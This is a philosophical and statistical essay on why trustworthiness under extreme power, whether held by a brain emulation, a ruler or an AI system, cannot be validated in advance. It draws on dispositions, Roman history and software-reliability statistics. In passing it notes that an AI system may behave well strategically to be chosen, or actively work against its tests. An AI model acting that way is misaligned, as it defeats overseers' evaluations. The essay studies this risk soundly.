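# Why trustworthiness under unprecedented power cannot be validated before it is granted

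## What it would take to validate trust before granting power

Before giving someone power, people usually look for signs that the person will use it well, such as a clean record, references, a test result or long acquaintance. In ordinary cases, they can learn over time how well these signs predict behavior. When the power is greater than anyone has held before, they have no earlier holders to learn from.

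Suppose a committee controls whole brain emulation, a hypothetical technology that scans a person's brain and runs a faithful imitation of that person on computers. The imitation would think a thousand times faster than the original, and a million copies could run at once. The only volunteer has run a large hospital for twenty years without scandal, her colleagues speak well of her, and she has done well on every psychological test the committee could find. The committee must decide whether to scan her. It cannot look up how earlier people with the same test results behaved after their scans, because there are no such people.

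Voters and parties face a milder version of this choice whenever they pick a head of government. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) want tests of malevolent traits that candidates cannot game, for heads of government, the first brain emulations, and the "human-in-the-loop" whose feedback might one day steer an increasingly capable AI. The candidate may also be an AI system itself. In that case, as *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* explains, developers must evaluate the untrusted system safely, but a useful deployment gives it at least some ability to do harm.

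### The terms

The *grantor* is whoever decides to hand over power, and the *candidate* is the person or AI system that may receive it. *Trustworthiness* is the disposition to use entrusted power in the interest of those who entrusted it, even when abusing it would benefit the candidate and go unpunished. A disposition is a tendency that a candidate can have without ever having had a chance to show it.

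This definition is narrower than some everyday uses of "trustworthy". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a trustworthy person is both competent and willing to do what others trust them to do. Only willingness matters here. A well-meaning but incompetent ruler is dangerous too, but competence is a separate problem with separate tests. Philosophers also disagree about motive. For Russell Hardin, trustworthy people look after our interests because they have an interest in keeping up the relationship. That may describe a shopkeeper and a regular customer, but it gives little assurance to a grantor whom the candidate will no longer need once in power. This is why the definition includes abuse that would benefit the candidate. Goodwill, a sense of duty or integrity would each satisfy it, provided the motive lasts after the candidate stops depending on the grantor. Trust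 is also usually trust *to do something*, so a candidate who is trustworthy with a hospital budget may not be trustworthy with an army.

*Power* has three components: the number of people one can affect, the range of options one has over them, and how little others can stop or undo one's choices. A prison guard has many options over a few people, but a court can overrule the guard. A finance minister affects millions but has fewer options, and parliament can reverse the budget the next year. *Extreme power* is power so great that no one else could stop or undo its holder's abuse. The most powerful dictators of the twentieth century came closer to it than most, but they could still lose wars, and they eventually died. Althaus and Baumann ask readers to imagine Hitler or Stalin with obedient advanced AI and mind uploading, which would let them keep ruling after death.

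A *predictor* is anything someone measures before the grant and uses to forecast conduct after it, such as a test score, a record or an evaluation result. The *outcome* is how the candidate behaves over the whole time in power, so a good first month is not enough to establish it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which calls for independent certification of AI systems, similarly argues that even a flawless test before release captures a single moment, while systems drift and users put them to unforeseen uses. *Validation* is checking a predictor against observed outcomes in the conditions where the grantor will rely on it.

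### Hiring, where validation works

Suppose a firm hires two hundred technicians a year and wants to know whether its structured interview, in which every applicant gets the same questions and the same scoring, identifies good technicians. It can record the scores, hire, and compare the scores with supervisors' ratings a year later. Psychologists call this a predictive design. In the quicker, concurrent design, the firm gives the interview to its current employees and compares their scores with their current performance. Both designs require performance data from people who are doing the job.

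Such studies have known requirements. The EEOC (1978), which enforces US laws against workplace discrimination, and other federal agencies adopted guidelines on employee selection that call for an adequate sample, a sufficient range of both test scores and job performance, and unbiased, reliable and relevant measures of that performance. (The agency is now close to withdrawing decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but the statistical requirements do not depend on their legal force.) The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) puts the validity and acceptance of the performance measure ahead of the strength of its statistical relationship with test scores. If supervisors give high ratings to people they like, a high correlation between test scores and those ratings is weak evidence that the test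 predicts job performance.

Hiring assessments predict job performance only modestly. Sackett, Zhang, Berry and Lievens reanalysed decades of hiring studies in 2022, and SIOP, the professional society of industrial and organizational psychologists, reports their estimates. Structured interviews were the best predictor, with an average correlation of .42 with job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction. The correlation was .40 for job knowledge tests, .38 for scored biographical questionnaires, .33 for work samples and .31 for tests of cognitive ability.

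If interview scores and performance both follow the usual bell curve, with a correlation of .42, and the firm hires only from the upper half of scores, about 64 percent of its hires will perform better than the median applicant (1/2 + arcsin(0.42)/π). Drawing lots would give 50 percent. More than a third of the hires still fall below the median, even with the best predictor on the list. But because the interview has been validated, the firm knows roughly how often it goes wrong and can plan for that.

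The firm can learn this because it makes many hires. With a little over forty, it would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a correlation of .42 at the usual level of statistical significance. In practice it needs more, since raw correlations tend to be lower than these corrected figures. The firm can also observe how the people it hired work. Conditions are stable, so next year's technicians will do much the same job as last year's. And the firm can recover from a bad hire. It may lose some money and annoy some customers, but it can then dismiss the technician and adjust the interview.

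Even so, for about half a century psychologists wrongly treated cognitive ability as the best predictor of job performance. Sackett and his colleagues argue that earlier researchers had inflated many estimates by applying a statistical correction suited to predictive studies to concurrent ones. They could find the mistake because they had those studies to reanalyse, whereas the committee with its one volunteer has no earlier studies to check.

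### The argument in numbered premises

The case against validating trust in advance runs as follows.

1. Trustworthiness under a given power shows itself only in someone who holds that power.
2. To validate a predictor of trustworthiness, a grantor needs outcomes, that is, observed conduct by people who held the power and for whom the predictor's value is known.
3. For extreme power such outcomes are few, and for power that nobody has held there are none.
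4. The few outcomes come from selected people, those who seized, inherited or received the power, and not from a cross-section of possible candidates.
5. Results from lesser power carry over to greater power only on the assumption that the predictor works alike in both, and results from lesser power cannot test that assumption.
6. Candidates may behave well in order to be chosen, whether or not they are trustworthy.
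7. The first failure may be irreversible, so the grantor may have no chance to learn from it.

Therefore no grantor can validate a predictor of trustworthiness under extreme power before granting that power.

Trustworthiness under power that nobody has held cannot be validated in advance, almost by definition, because validation needs outcomes from the conditions of use and none exist. A critic could fairly call this trivial. The more substantive question is whether conduct under lesser power predicts conduct under greater power, as practically everyone who has chosen a leader has assumed. If twenty years of running a hospital are a sound guide to what the volunteer would do as a million fast copies, the lack of direct outcomes hardly matters. If they are not, her record is evidence only that she can be trusted with a hospital.

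Selection and strategic good behaviour make the available record harder to interpret, even for positions that a few people have held. Irreversibility also prevents us from collecting new data as employers do, by hiring someone and seeing how they behave.

### Validation and reasonable belief

Someone could accept all of this and still trust the volunteer without contradiction. It can be reasonable to believe that she is trustworthy even if no one can validate the claim. And even if believing it were unreasonable, that wouldn't mean she is probably untrustworthy.

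The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, describes the central difficulty of AI safety in terms close to the numbered argument. Developers can train and test a system only in safe situations, but it must also behave safely in situations too dangerous to test, and they cannot retry after a catastrophe. Carlsmith thinks this problem might not be so hard on its own. He is quite confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, even if Bob has never had the chance. Engineers also landed people on the moon, which had to go right on the first attempt that mattered. And a system only has to be safe in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every conceivable one.

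The two examples support belief in different ways. Confidence in Bob rests partly on extensive experience with people like him in similar situations, since friends hike along cliffs and cook for one another all the time and murder is rare. There is less of this experience to draw on as the power grows. The moon landing is a better parallel for unprecedented power. Nobody had landed on the moon before, but the engineers had tested the parts and could use physical theory to predict how they would behave together. It is unclear whether anyone has a comparable theory of character. For AI systems, Carlsmith himself lists further obstacles, including that the system may actively work against the tests and that its internal reasoning is hard to follow.

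Philosophers of trust draw a related distinction. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, trust is *justified* when it is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence, and *well-grounded* when the trusted person is trustworthy. Either can hold without the other. The committee may have good reason to trust its volunteer and be wrong about her, or may turn her down for lack of evidence when she would have served everyone well. The lack of a validation study isn't evidence against her. If the committee thought before any testing that nine in ten people like her would prove trustworthy, learning that its tests are unvalidated gives it no reason to lower that estimate.

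A 90 percent chance that the candidate is trustworthy may still be far too low to justify the grant. Let *p* be the probability that the candidate is trustworthy, *G* what the people affected gain from a trustworthy holder, and *L* what they lose to an untrustworthy one, both compared with making no grant. On a simple expected-value calculation, the grant is worth making only if *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently *p* > *L*/(*L* + *G*). When the possible loss equals the possible gain, any probability above 50 percent is enough. When the loss is a hundred times the gain, the grantor needs a probability above 99 percent. An employer can work with a rough idea of its error rate, but a grantor of extreme power may have to distinguish 90 percent from 99, and it is hard to see how it could do so without observed outcomes.

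### What would refute the argument

A single good ruler would not be enough to validate a predictor of trustworthiness. Althaus and Baumann name Marcus Aurelius, Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew among people who rose within rather autocratic regimes and still enacted relatively beneficial policies. Such cases show that great power need not end in atrocity. Validating a predictor would require showing that some measure taken before these people gained power distinguished them from worse rulers, and that it would do so again under the unprecedented power now on offer.

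If we could read the disposition directly, from a brain scan or an AI system's internal workings, the claim that it shows itself only under power would be false. Such a reading would itself need to be validated, though. Althaus and Baumann hope that brain imaging might catch malevolent people whom questionnaires miss, but they point out that researchers need known examples to build such a measure, and that diagnosed psychopaths are unrepresentative of the people who escape diagnosis. Without outcomes to check it against, the reading would have to rest on a theory of how the disposition works that is well confirmed by other evidence.

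A good theory of why people abuse power could also validate trust in advance. It would have to predict conduct correctly at successive levels of power, including levels not used to build it, and explain why nothing relevant changes above the highest level observed. There would then be independent evidence for the assumption that conduct under lesser power predicts conduct under greater power. A long record of good conduct at low levels would not be enough by itself.

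Granting power gradually works for much of the process, because as long as the grantor can take the power back, it can recover from failures and observe the outcome of each step. Carlsmith notes that a first success in dangerous conditions can be meaningful evidence for the approach behind it, but that each further leap is a new try with no room for failure. The power becomes extreme at the step after which nobody can take it back, and the grantor has to take that step before seeing any outcomes from beyond it.

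## Trustworthiness as a disposition that only power can display

According to the first premise, only someone who holds a given power can display trustworthiness under it. Trustworthiness is in this way like fragility, philosophers' standard example of a disposition. A wine glass may stand in a cupboard for fifty years without breaking, and it is fragile the whole time. Its fragility, unlike its height, concerns an event that may never happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains that two objects can differ in their dispositions purely because of what they might do, even if neither ever does it.

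### What the volunteer would do

The obvious way to define a disposition is by what a thing would do. On the *simple conditional analysis*, a thing is disposed at a given time to respond in some way to a stimulus if and only if it would respond that way if it met the stimulus at that time. A fragile glass, for example, is one that would break if struck. David Lewis (1997) states this analysis in *Finkish Dispositions* in order to reject it.

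For the committee's volunteer, the stimulus is receiving the power, along with chances to profit from abusing it without being punished. The response is to keep using it for the people who entrusted it to her. So she is trustworthy with that power today if and only if she would not abuse it if she received it today. We reason about friends in the same way. In an example from John Doris's *Character and Consistency*, someone who thought Andrew was loyal changes his mind when Andrew fails to take his side at a meeting.

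If the volunteer's trustworthiness consists in what she would do with the power, the direct way to observe it is to give her the power and watch. A glassmaker can test how fragile a batch is by breaking a few glasses from it, but the committee can't test a sample because it has only one volunteer.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle agrees with Bias of Priene's saying that office will show the man. His reason is that many people behave well in their own affairs but not toward others, and a ruler necessarily deals with others. Since a hospital director does too, this reason supports the view that some responsibility for others shows character, which is weaker than the claim that only unprecedented power shows how someone would use it.

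Dispositions also come in degrees. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that a thing has a disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of fully specified scenarios. For a ruler, the scenarios might include a war, a personal insult or ten years of flattery. Someone who would behave well in 999 out of 1,000 of them is trustworthy by any ordinary standard. But if a million copies of her each met a different scenario, about a thousand would behave badly. (In practice, copies of one mind would often all fail or all behave well.) *The Indispensability of Character* points out that people used to describe character partly by what someone might possibly do, as when they called a person "capable of great cruelty". Such a remote possibility hardly matters in most jobs, but it may matter a great deal when someone holds extreme power.

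### If power would change her

In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin published a counterexample to the conditional analysis of dispositions. A wire is *live* if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to an "electro-fink", a device that detects an approaching conductor and instantly makes the wire live. The wire would conduct if touched, even though it is dead until then. If the device works in reverse, it makes a live wire dead whenever a conductor touches it, so the wire is live but would not conduct if touched. As *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* (Schrenk, 2010) summarizes the result, the truth of the conditional is neither sufficient nor necessary for having the disposition.

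Lewis calls a disposition *finkish* if it would vanish as soon as it was tested. The lack of a disposition can be finkish too, as with the dead wire. If the volunteer is honest and kind today, but holding the power would destroy both qualities, then her trustworthiness is finkish.

Power could work as a fink even if it took years to change her. Even if she behaved well until the change was complete, she would not have displayed her trustworthiness, because using power well for as long as one holds it is a very slow response that can be interrupted. A ruler who uses power well for five years and then stops has begun that response without completing it. Lewis makes a similar point about wires. A circuit-breaker doesn't have to act instantly to prevent an electrocution, since it only has to cut the current before enough has flowed.

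On Lewis's view, such a person is trustworthy today. He holds that a disposition depends on a *causal basis*, some property of the thing itself that joins with the stimulus to produce the response. On his repaired analysis, leaving out refinements, a thing has the disposition if it has such a property now and if that property and the stimulus would together cause the response, provided the thing kept the property for long enough. The volunteer's basis might be her concern for other people. If she received the power and kept that concern, it would lead her to use the power well. She would in fact lose it, but that makes no difference to what she is like now. Lewis compares a glass whose owner, a sorcerer, would cast a protective spell the instant anything struck it. The glass is physically identical to others from the same production line, which are fragile, so it must be fragile too.

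The sorcerer is outside the glass, but a person's corruption may come partly from within. Kittle (2015) discusses Randolph Clarke's example of a man who has the muscles to lift heavy objects but also an internal condition that saps his strength whenever he touches one. It is at least odd to call him strong. Sungho Choi denies that dispositions can have such internal finks. Handfield and Bird similarly argue, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, that we can't credit someone with a straightforward disposition to follow a rule if lasting features of that person interfere with it. By the same reasoning, if the volunteer's weakness for flattery would undo her honesty once she had a court around her, she was never trustworthy with that much power. Philosophers still disagree about whether dispositions can have internal finks.

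The committee can act without settling the dispute. It needs to know whether the volunteer would abuse the power, whichever description of her present state is correct. If it learned that she is trustworthy now but would stop being so once she had the power, it should refuse her. But the source of the change matters in practice. If sycophants would corrupt her, the committee could try to surround her with people who will contradict her, at least while it still has a say. If the change would come from within, the committee would have to detect her susceptibility in advance.

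### Power reveals, changes or attracts

After winning a civil war in 82 BC, the Roman general Sulla had six thousand captives killed in the circus while he addressed the senate nearby. When the senators heard the screams, he told them to pay attention to his speech. In *Life of Sulla*, Plutarch compares him with his rival Marius, who was harsh from the start and grew harsher with power. Sulla, by contrast, had been cheerful since his youth, wept easily out of pity, and had used his early successes with moderation. Plutarch asks whether power changed Sulla's nature or exposed an existing baseness, and leaves the question for another work.

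If power reveals character, a bad ruler was untrustworthy from the beginning, but something held the disposition in check. Philosophers call this *masking*. Packing material, for example, keeps a fragile glass from breaking without making it less fragile. Similarly, auditors, courts and the need for colleagues' goodwill could keep a hospital director from stealing without making her trustworthy. Her twenty years without scandal might then show only that these constraints worked. The committee could still, in principle, test her trustworthiness in advance, because the disposition it wants to measure already exists.

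If power changes character, even a perfect account of the volunteer's present character could mislead the committee. The committee would also have to know how, how much and how quickly power changes people like her. Psychologists have looked for such effects in experiments with small amounts of power, but someone would have to hold great power for years before anyone could observe its long-term effects.

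Power may also attract people who are likely to misuse it. If so, history's tyrants are a poor guide to what a randomly chosen person would do. Plato thought a city was governed best when its rulers were the people least eager to rule. The committee should then ask why its volunteer came forward when nobody else did. Her motive may be benign, but a committee that waits for volunteers is already selecting partly for ambition.

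Each explanation predicts a different pattern. If power reveals character, misconduct should begin soon after the restraints are gone. If power changes people, their conduct should worsen with time in office even when the restraints stay the same. If power attracts the wrong people, rulers chosen by lot or birth should behave better than those who fought their way up. These patterns are hard to tell apart in practice. A patient schemer who behaves well for years, until the last rival is dead, can look like someone power changed, and an heir to the throne may behave badly because he grew up surrounded by flatterers. More than one explanation, and possibly all three, may also hold for the same ruler. Althaus and Baumann's malevolent actors, for example, seek power and have reason to hide their malevolence until they have it.

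### The ring of Gyges

In the second book of Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of a Lydian shepherd, traditionally known as Gyges, who finds a ring that lets him become invisible at will. He uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king with her help and take the throne. Glaucon then imagines giving one such ring to a just person and another to an unjust person, and predicts that both would behave the same way. He is presenting the view, which he wants Socrates to refute, that people are just only because they cannot get away with injustice.

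This is an extreme version of the claim that power reveals character, and it rests on a prediction, since nobody has observed anyone with such a ring. The ring also removes far fewer constraints than it seems to. It prevents detection, but the shepherd still has only one body, he has to sleep, a guard might hit him by luck, and he needs an accomplice to kill the king. Until he takes the throne, he can affect only the few people within his reach.

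Someone who stayed honest with the ring would have passed a demanding test of honesty without supervision. That would be good evidence against Glaucon's prediction, but it wouldn't show what she would do with an army or a treasury. It would show even less about whether power would change her, because being invisible doesn't expose her to the deference and flattery that rulers receive.

### Four emperors in one year

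Rome had four emperors in AD 69, so historians can compare men who held the same office in close succession. The main account is Tacitus's *Histories*, written about four decades later.

Before he became emperor, Galba, the first of the four, had served with distinction in Germany and had governed Africa and then Nearer Spain well. He came to power in his seventies, and his soldiers murdered him after about seven months. Tacitus wrote that if Galba had never been emperor, "no one would have doubted his ability to reign" (Project Gutenberg translation).

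In Tacitus's account, Galba stayed much the same man when he became emperor, but the office exposed weaknesses that his earlier posts had concealed. His noble birth and the dangers of the time had made his apathy look like prudence, an easy mistake under emperors who punished initiative. The soldiers had once praised his severity, but after fourteen years of Nero they resented it.

Many of those weaknesses were failures of competence. Galba could not see that his friends were dishonest, and members of his household put favors up for sale. Some of his other acts were closer to abuse of power, such as having a consul-elect and a former consul executed without a hearing. His case is therefore better evidence that a successful governor can fail as emperor than that a good governor will become a tyrant.

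Vespasian, the last of the four, came to power with a mixed reputation. Tacitus calls him the only emperor up to that time who changed for the better. Some translations add that power changed him, but that isn't in the Latin. If power did change him, his unfitness was finkish, and an accurate test of his character beforehand would have rejected a man who went on to rule well. Such mistakes are easy to overlook because rejected candidates never get to show how they would have ruled.

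The evidence that Vespasian improved is thin, however. Damon (2006), in *Potior utroque Vespasianus*, notes that the surviving *Histories* cover only Vespasian's first eight months or so as emperor, which he spent away from Rome, and leave us "in the dark" about Tacitus's view of the rest of his decade in power. Tacitus also acknowledges that his career began under Vespasian, though he promises to write without favor.

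Holding an office reveals a person's character only if they hold it long enough, and securely enough, to stop needing other people's approval. Otho, who became Roman emperor by having Galba murdered, never reached that point, and his reign left his character uncertain. He had been Nero's companion in extravagance, though he had also governed Lusitania well. As emperor he surprised everyone by putting off his pleasures, behaving as his position required and pardoning a prominent supporter of Galba. People suspected hypocrisy and grew more alarmed. He ruled for only three months, which Tacitus writes was too short a time to show whether he had forgotten the senators' earlier insults or was merely postponing revenge. He also needed the senate's support, as a rival army was marching on Italy.

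### Whether candidates can predict themselves

Shortly before his death, Galba adopted a young nobleman, Piso, as his heir. In the speech Tacitus gives him, Galba warns that good fortune tests people more severely than bad. Piso may intend to remain loyal to his friends and to liberty, but the servility of others will wear down his resolve. Piso answers respectfully and modestly. Otho's men killed him a few days later, so nobody found out whether power would have changed him.

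*Transformative Experience* (2014), by the philosopher L. A. Paul, gives a general reason to doubt such self-knowledge. Some experiences teach people what they could not have learned any other way, as seeing color would for someone who had always lived in a black-and-white room. Some also change what people care about. People usually choose by imagining each outcome and asking how much they would value it. Paul argues that this method does not work for experiences that both teach and change people in these ways, such as having a first child, because people can't properly imagine the outcome beforehand and may value it by different standards afterwards.

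Becoming a million fast copies would surely be transformative in both ways. But Paul's argument is mainly about how to value a future experience, and the committee wants to predict conduct. People can often predict what they would do in a situation even if they can't imagine what it would feel like. Someone who has never been drunk may be quite sure that she wouldn't commit murder while drunk. Prospective parents can also ask other parents how having children changed them. The volunteer has no one to ask, so her confidence has to rest on how she acted when she had far less power.

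Her sincerity doesn't solve the problem. When she promises to give up the power after ten years, she reports an intention she has now. If power changes what she cares about, she may later regard the promise as a naive mistake and sincerely take her own corruption for growing wisdom. If she foresees this, she can ask the committee to bind her in advance, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast. But a binding works only while someone else can enforce it, and if someone can, her power isn't extreme.

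### Looking for the cause instead

A critic can reject the first premise by appealing to Lewis's own account. If a disposition has a causal basis, that basis already exists, and someone could in principle find it without triggering the disposition. An engineer can measure a crack in a turbine blade and judge that the blade will fail under load without running it until it breaks. Perhaps a brain scan could reveal the volunteer's character in the same way.

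This seems right in principle, so the premise is better read as a claim about how trustworthiness is displayed in conduct than about what anyone could ever know. But inspection would have to reveal more than the volunteer's present motive. Lewis notes that different things may be fragile for different reasons, and the reasons people are trustworthy probably vary even more. One person might be trustworthy out of sympathy and another out of religious duty. One basis may also replace another. Lewis describes a glass that would lose one basis for fragility when struck but gain another in time to break. Similarly, a ruler might begin by governing well out of gratitude and continue out of pride in her work. The committee would therefore also have to find whatever might weaken or replace the volunteer's motive under power, and anything else that might block its effects.

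To connect its findings to conduct, an inspection would also need a theory as well confirmed as the one engineers have for cracked blades. Researchers can examine an AI model's internals far more closely than a living brain, but they have the same difficulty connecting what they find to conduct under power.

Brain emulation would let the committee create duplicates of the volunteer from a scan. Lewis holds that exact duplicates have the same dispositions, at least under the same laws of nature. The committee could run one copy in a simulated world, give it apparent power over millions of people, and observe it for several simulated decades. Its conduct would be strong evidence about any other copy started from the same scan, provided it could not tell that the power was simulated. But if the volunteer knew about the plan before her scan, every copy would know about it too and have reason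 to wonder whether its power was real.

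## Too few people have held extreme power to show who is safe with it

According to the third premise, there are few observed outcomes for extreme power, and none for power that nobody has held. A few cases are still some evidence, and the calculation below estimates how much. It assumes, in the grantor's favor, that past holders are a fair sample of possible candidates, although they were a selected group, and that all of them behaved well.

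### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose the committee finds *n* people who once held the power on offer. Before they got it, they all had the same test results and the same kind of record as the volunteer, and none of them went on to abuse it. Let *p* be the probability that such a person would abuse the power. If the cases are independent, the chance that all *n* behave well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By the usual convention, the committee can rule out any value of *p* that would produce such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value it cannot rule out is the solution of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which is

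*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has suffered a given side effect. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is close to 3/*n* for all but the smallest samples, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

| Holders observed, none abusive | Highest abuse rate not ruled out | Rule of three (3/*n*) |
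|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | no use |
| 3 | 63% | no use |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Even if ten people had held extreme power and none had abused it, it could still be true that one in four such people would. If the possible loss were a hundred times the possible gain, a committee would need to be 99 percent sure, and it would have to find 299 people who had held such power without abusing it. Only people who resembled the volunteer on the committee's tests would count towards that number, so a list of thirty rulers might yield ten usable cases or fewer.

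Some statisticians think the rule of three is too pessimistic. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reaction in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent, but the older agent caused such reactions in only 0.15 percent of patients, and nobody had reason to think the new one was ten times worse. They prefer to be open about what they already know, even if the estimate is less conservative, so they start from the older agent's risk and get an upper limit of 0.11 percent.

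This is good advice for anyone who has an older agent to compare with. The committee's nearest equivalent is the conduct of people with less power, and the dispute is about whether that comparison is fair. Without such knowledge, a small sample supports few conclusions. Winkler and colleagues show that after ten trials without an event, the upper limit on the event's probability can range from almost zero to 24 percent, depending on which supposedly neutral starting assumption the statistician picks.

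For power that nobody has held, *n* is zero. Since (1 − *p*)^0 equals 1 for every *p* below 1, the committee cannot rule out any abuse rate. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about failures that testers have not yet seen. Without assumptions about the inputs an AI system will receive, the only upper bound testers can set on the probability of such failures before collecting data is 1.

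### Rulers are neither independent nor alike

Historical datasets cover many rulers. Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza compiled Archigos, a dataset of the leaders of 188 countries from 1875 to 2004 that records how they came to power and what happened to them in the year after they lost it. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) count 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. If each of these cases were a separate trial of the same thing, researchers could detect quite rare failures.

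But about half of the regime changes that Geddes and colleagues study replaced one autocracy with another. A new autocrat often takes over the old one's police, prisons and enemies, and may have learned to rule by serving him. Rulers also copy their neighbors and depend on the same foreign patrons. Suppose that thirty good rulers came from ten dynasties of three, whose members always behave alike. The committee then has only ten independent observations, and the highest abuse rate it cannot rule out rises from 9.5 to 26 percent.

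Rulers also differ from one another. If each of the thirty had a different probability of abusing power, the bound would still hold for their average, but the committee wants to know about one candidate, who may be far from average. A medieval king who needed his barons' soldiers had different temptations and means from a twentieth-century dictator with a secret police force, and neither could copy himself. The more closely the committee requires past cases to resemble its own, the fewer it has, and it has none that resemble a million fast copies of one person.

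### The same limit in engineering

The committee could count days in office instead of rulers, much as engineers often measure a machine's reliability by its hours of operation, but this would give no more assurance about the next twenty years. The volunteer has run her hospital for about 7,300 days without scandal. If the days were independent trials, the rule of three would put her daily risk of misconduct below about 0.04 percent. Over another 7,300 days, a daily risk at that limit adds up to a 95 percent chance of misconduct, the figure in the first row of the table.

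Engineers ran into this difficulty when they began using software to control aircraft. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this limit would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testers running ten thousand copies at once would still expect to wait about 114 years for the first failure, and one failure would be too few for a reliable estimate.

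The two NASA researchers also examined ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. But for six programs from an earlier experiment, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Another is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority result, so that the system fails only when at least two versions fail together. If each version fails independently once in a million runs, joint failures are extremely rare. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A grantor who divides power among three people is similarly betting that the same flattery or crisis won't corrupt them all.

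Testers also cannot confirm independence where it matters most. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true figure were once in ten million, a century of testing would probably still reveal no joint failure, and testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. Butler and Finelli write that "negative results are possible, but never positive results." Experiments can disprove independence when failures are common, but they cannot establish it when failures must be extremely rare.

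In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) use Bayesian reasoning to conclude that an observer who begins with no opinion and sees a program run for a time *t* without failure should give only even odds that it will run for another *t*. By this reasoning, ten good years from a ruler would justify even odds on ten more. This estimate assumes the risk stays constant, which is optimistic if power corrupts people gradually.

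Observers usually have an opinion beforehand, and Littlewood and Strigini calculate how strong it would have to be. In one of their examples, a program must have an even chance of surviving a million hours, and it has run for a thousand hours without failing. An observer can accept the program only if they already believed before the test that its chance of surviving a million hours was about 46 percent. The test raises this to 50 percent, so nearly all of the final confidence has to rest on other evidence.

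The volunteer's case would be similar to the aircraft software's. A million copies of her, each thinking a thousand times faster than she does, would together accumulate a billion years of experience in one calendar year. They would match her twenty years at the hospital in less than a second, so the committee would be using a short record to predict an enormous amount of future conduct.

Dependence between trials can also make a clean record misleading. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Salako and Zhao show that assuming independence can make reliability estimates "extremely optimistic", because software with an unacceptably high failure rate may still be very likely to get through a long test without failing. Their *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adds that if an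 assessor starts with too little confidence in the system, a long run of successes can eventually reduce it. The successes may then be better evidence that the trials are alike than that the system is reliable. The volunteer's 7,300 days were also alike, because the auditors, board and law stayed the same.

Some systems are very reliable, such as the American telephone switches Littlewood and Strigini mention, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. People learned this by using many switches for a long time, and they could repair the ones that failed. Airlines likewise learn from crashes because other aircraft survive, as do the authorities who can ground them. People who grant extreme power cannot learn this way if the first holder to abuse it can stop anyone from acting on what was learned.

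One promising exception is a system that can be tested much faster than it is used. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives only one input a month would need 16 days of testing if testers can check each input in a tenth of a second. Simulated reigns by copies of the volunteer might allow similarly fast testing. At a thousand times normal speed, twenty years would take about a week, and the committee could run 300 reigns side by side. But the copies would have to believe that their power was real and face situations like the ones they would later meet.

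### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

Even with a test of known accuracy, a grantor would need to know the *base rate*, the share of candidates who would abuse the power. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains why. The US Department of Energy had asked for a review of polygraph tests as a way to find security risks among its employees.

The National Research Council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. On this index, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.90 means a randomly chosen spy looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen loyal employee nine times out of ten. Examiners must choose a threshold, the level of suspicion at which someone fails. The first four columns below come from the council, and the last is derived from them.

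| Share of spies the threshold should catch | Spies caught | Spies who pass | Loyal employees flagged | Chance that a flagged employee is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 340 | 1.4% |
| 20% | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

With the lowest target, the test classifies 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but eight of the ten spies pass. Declaring everyone loyal without testing them would be right 99.9 percent of the time. The same test looks far better on 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. At the 80 percent setting, it flags 4,800 suspects, 4,000 of them guilty. The difference comes entirely from the base rate, which the National Research Council found matters more than the test's accuracy or the choice of threshold.

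Real polygraph tests are probably less accurate than this. The council found 57 studies good enough to measure accuracy, and all of them concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes. Examiners in those studies could ask about a definite act, such as whether someone had taken a particular file home yesterday. In screening, they have to ask whether someone has *ever* revealed classified information to an unauthorized person, and an honest employee may not be sure what counts. Laboratory participants also had much less to lose by failing than a real spy, who may have trained to beat the test.

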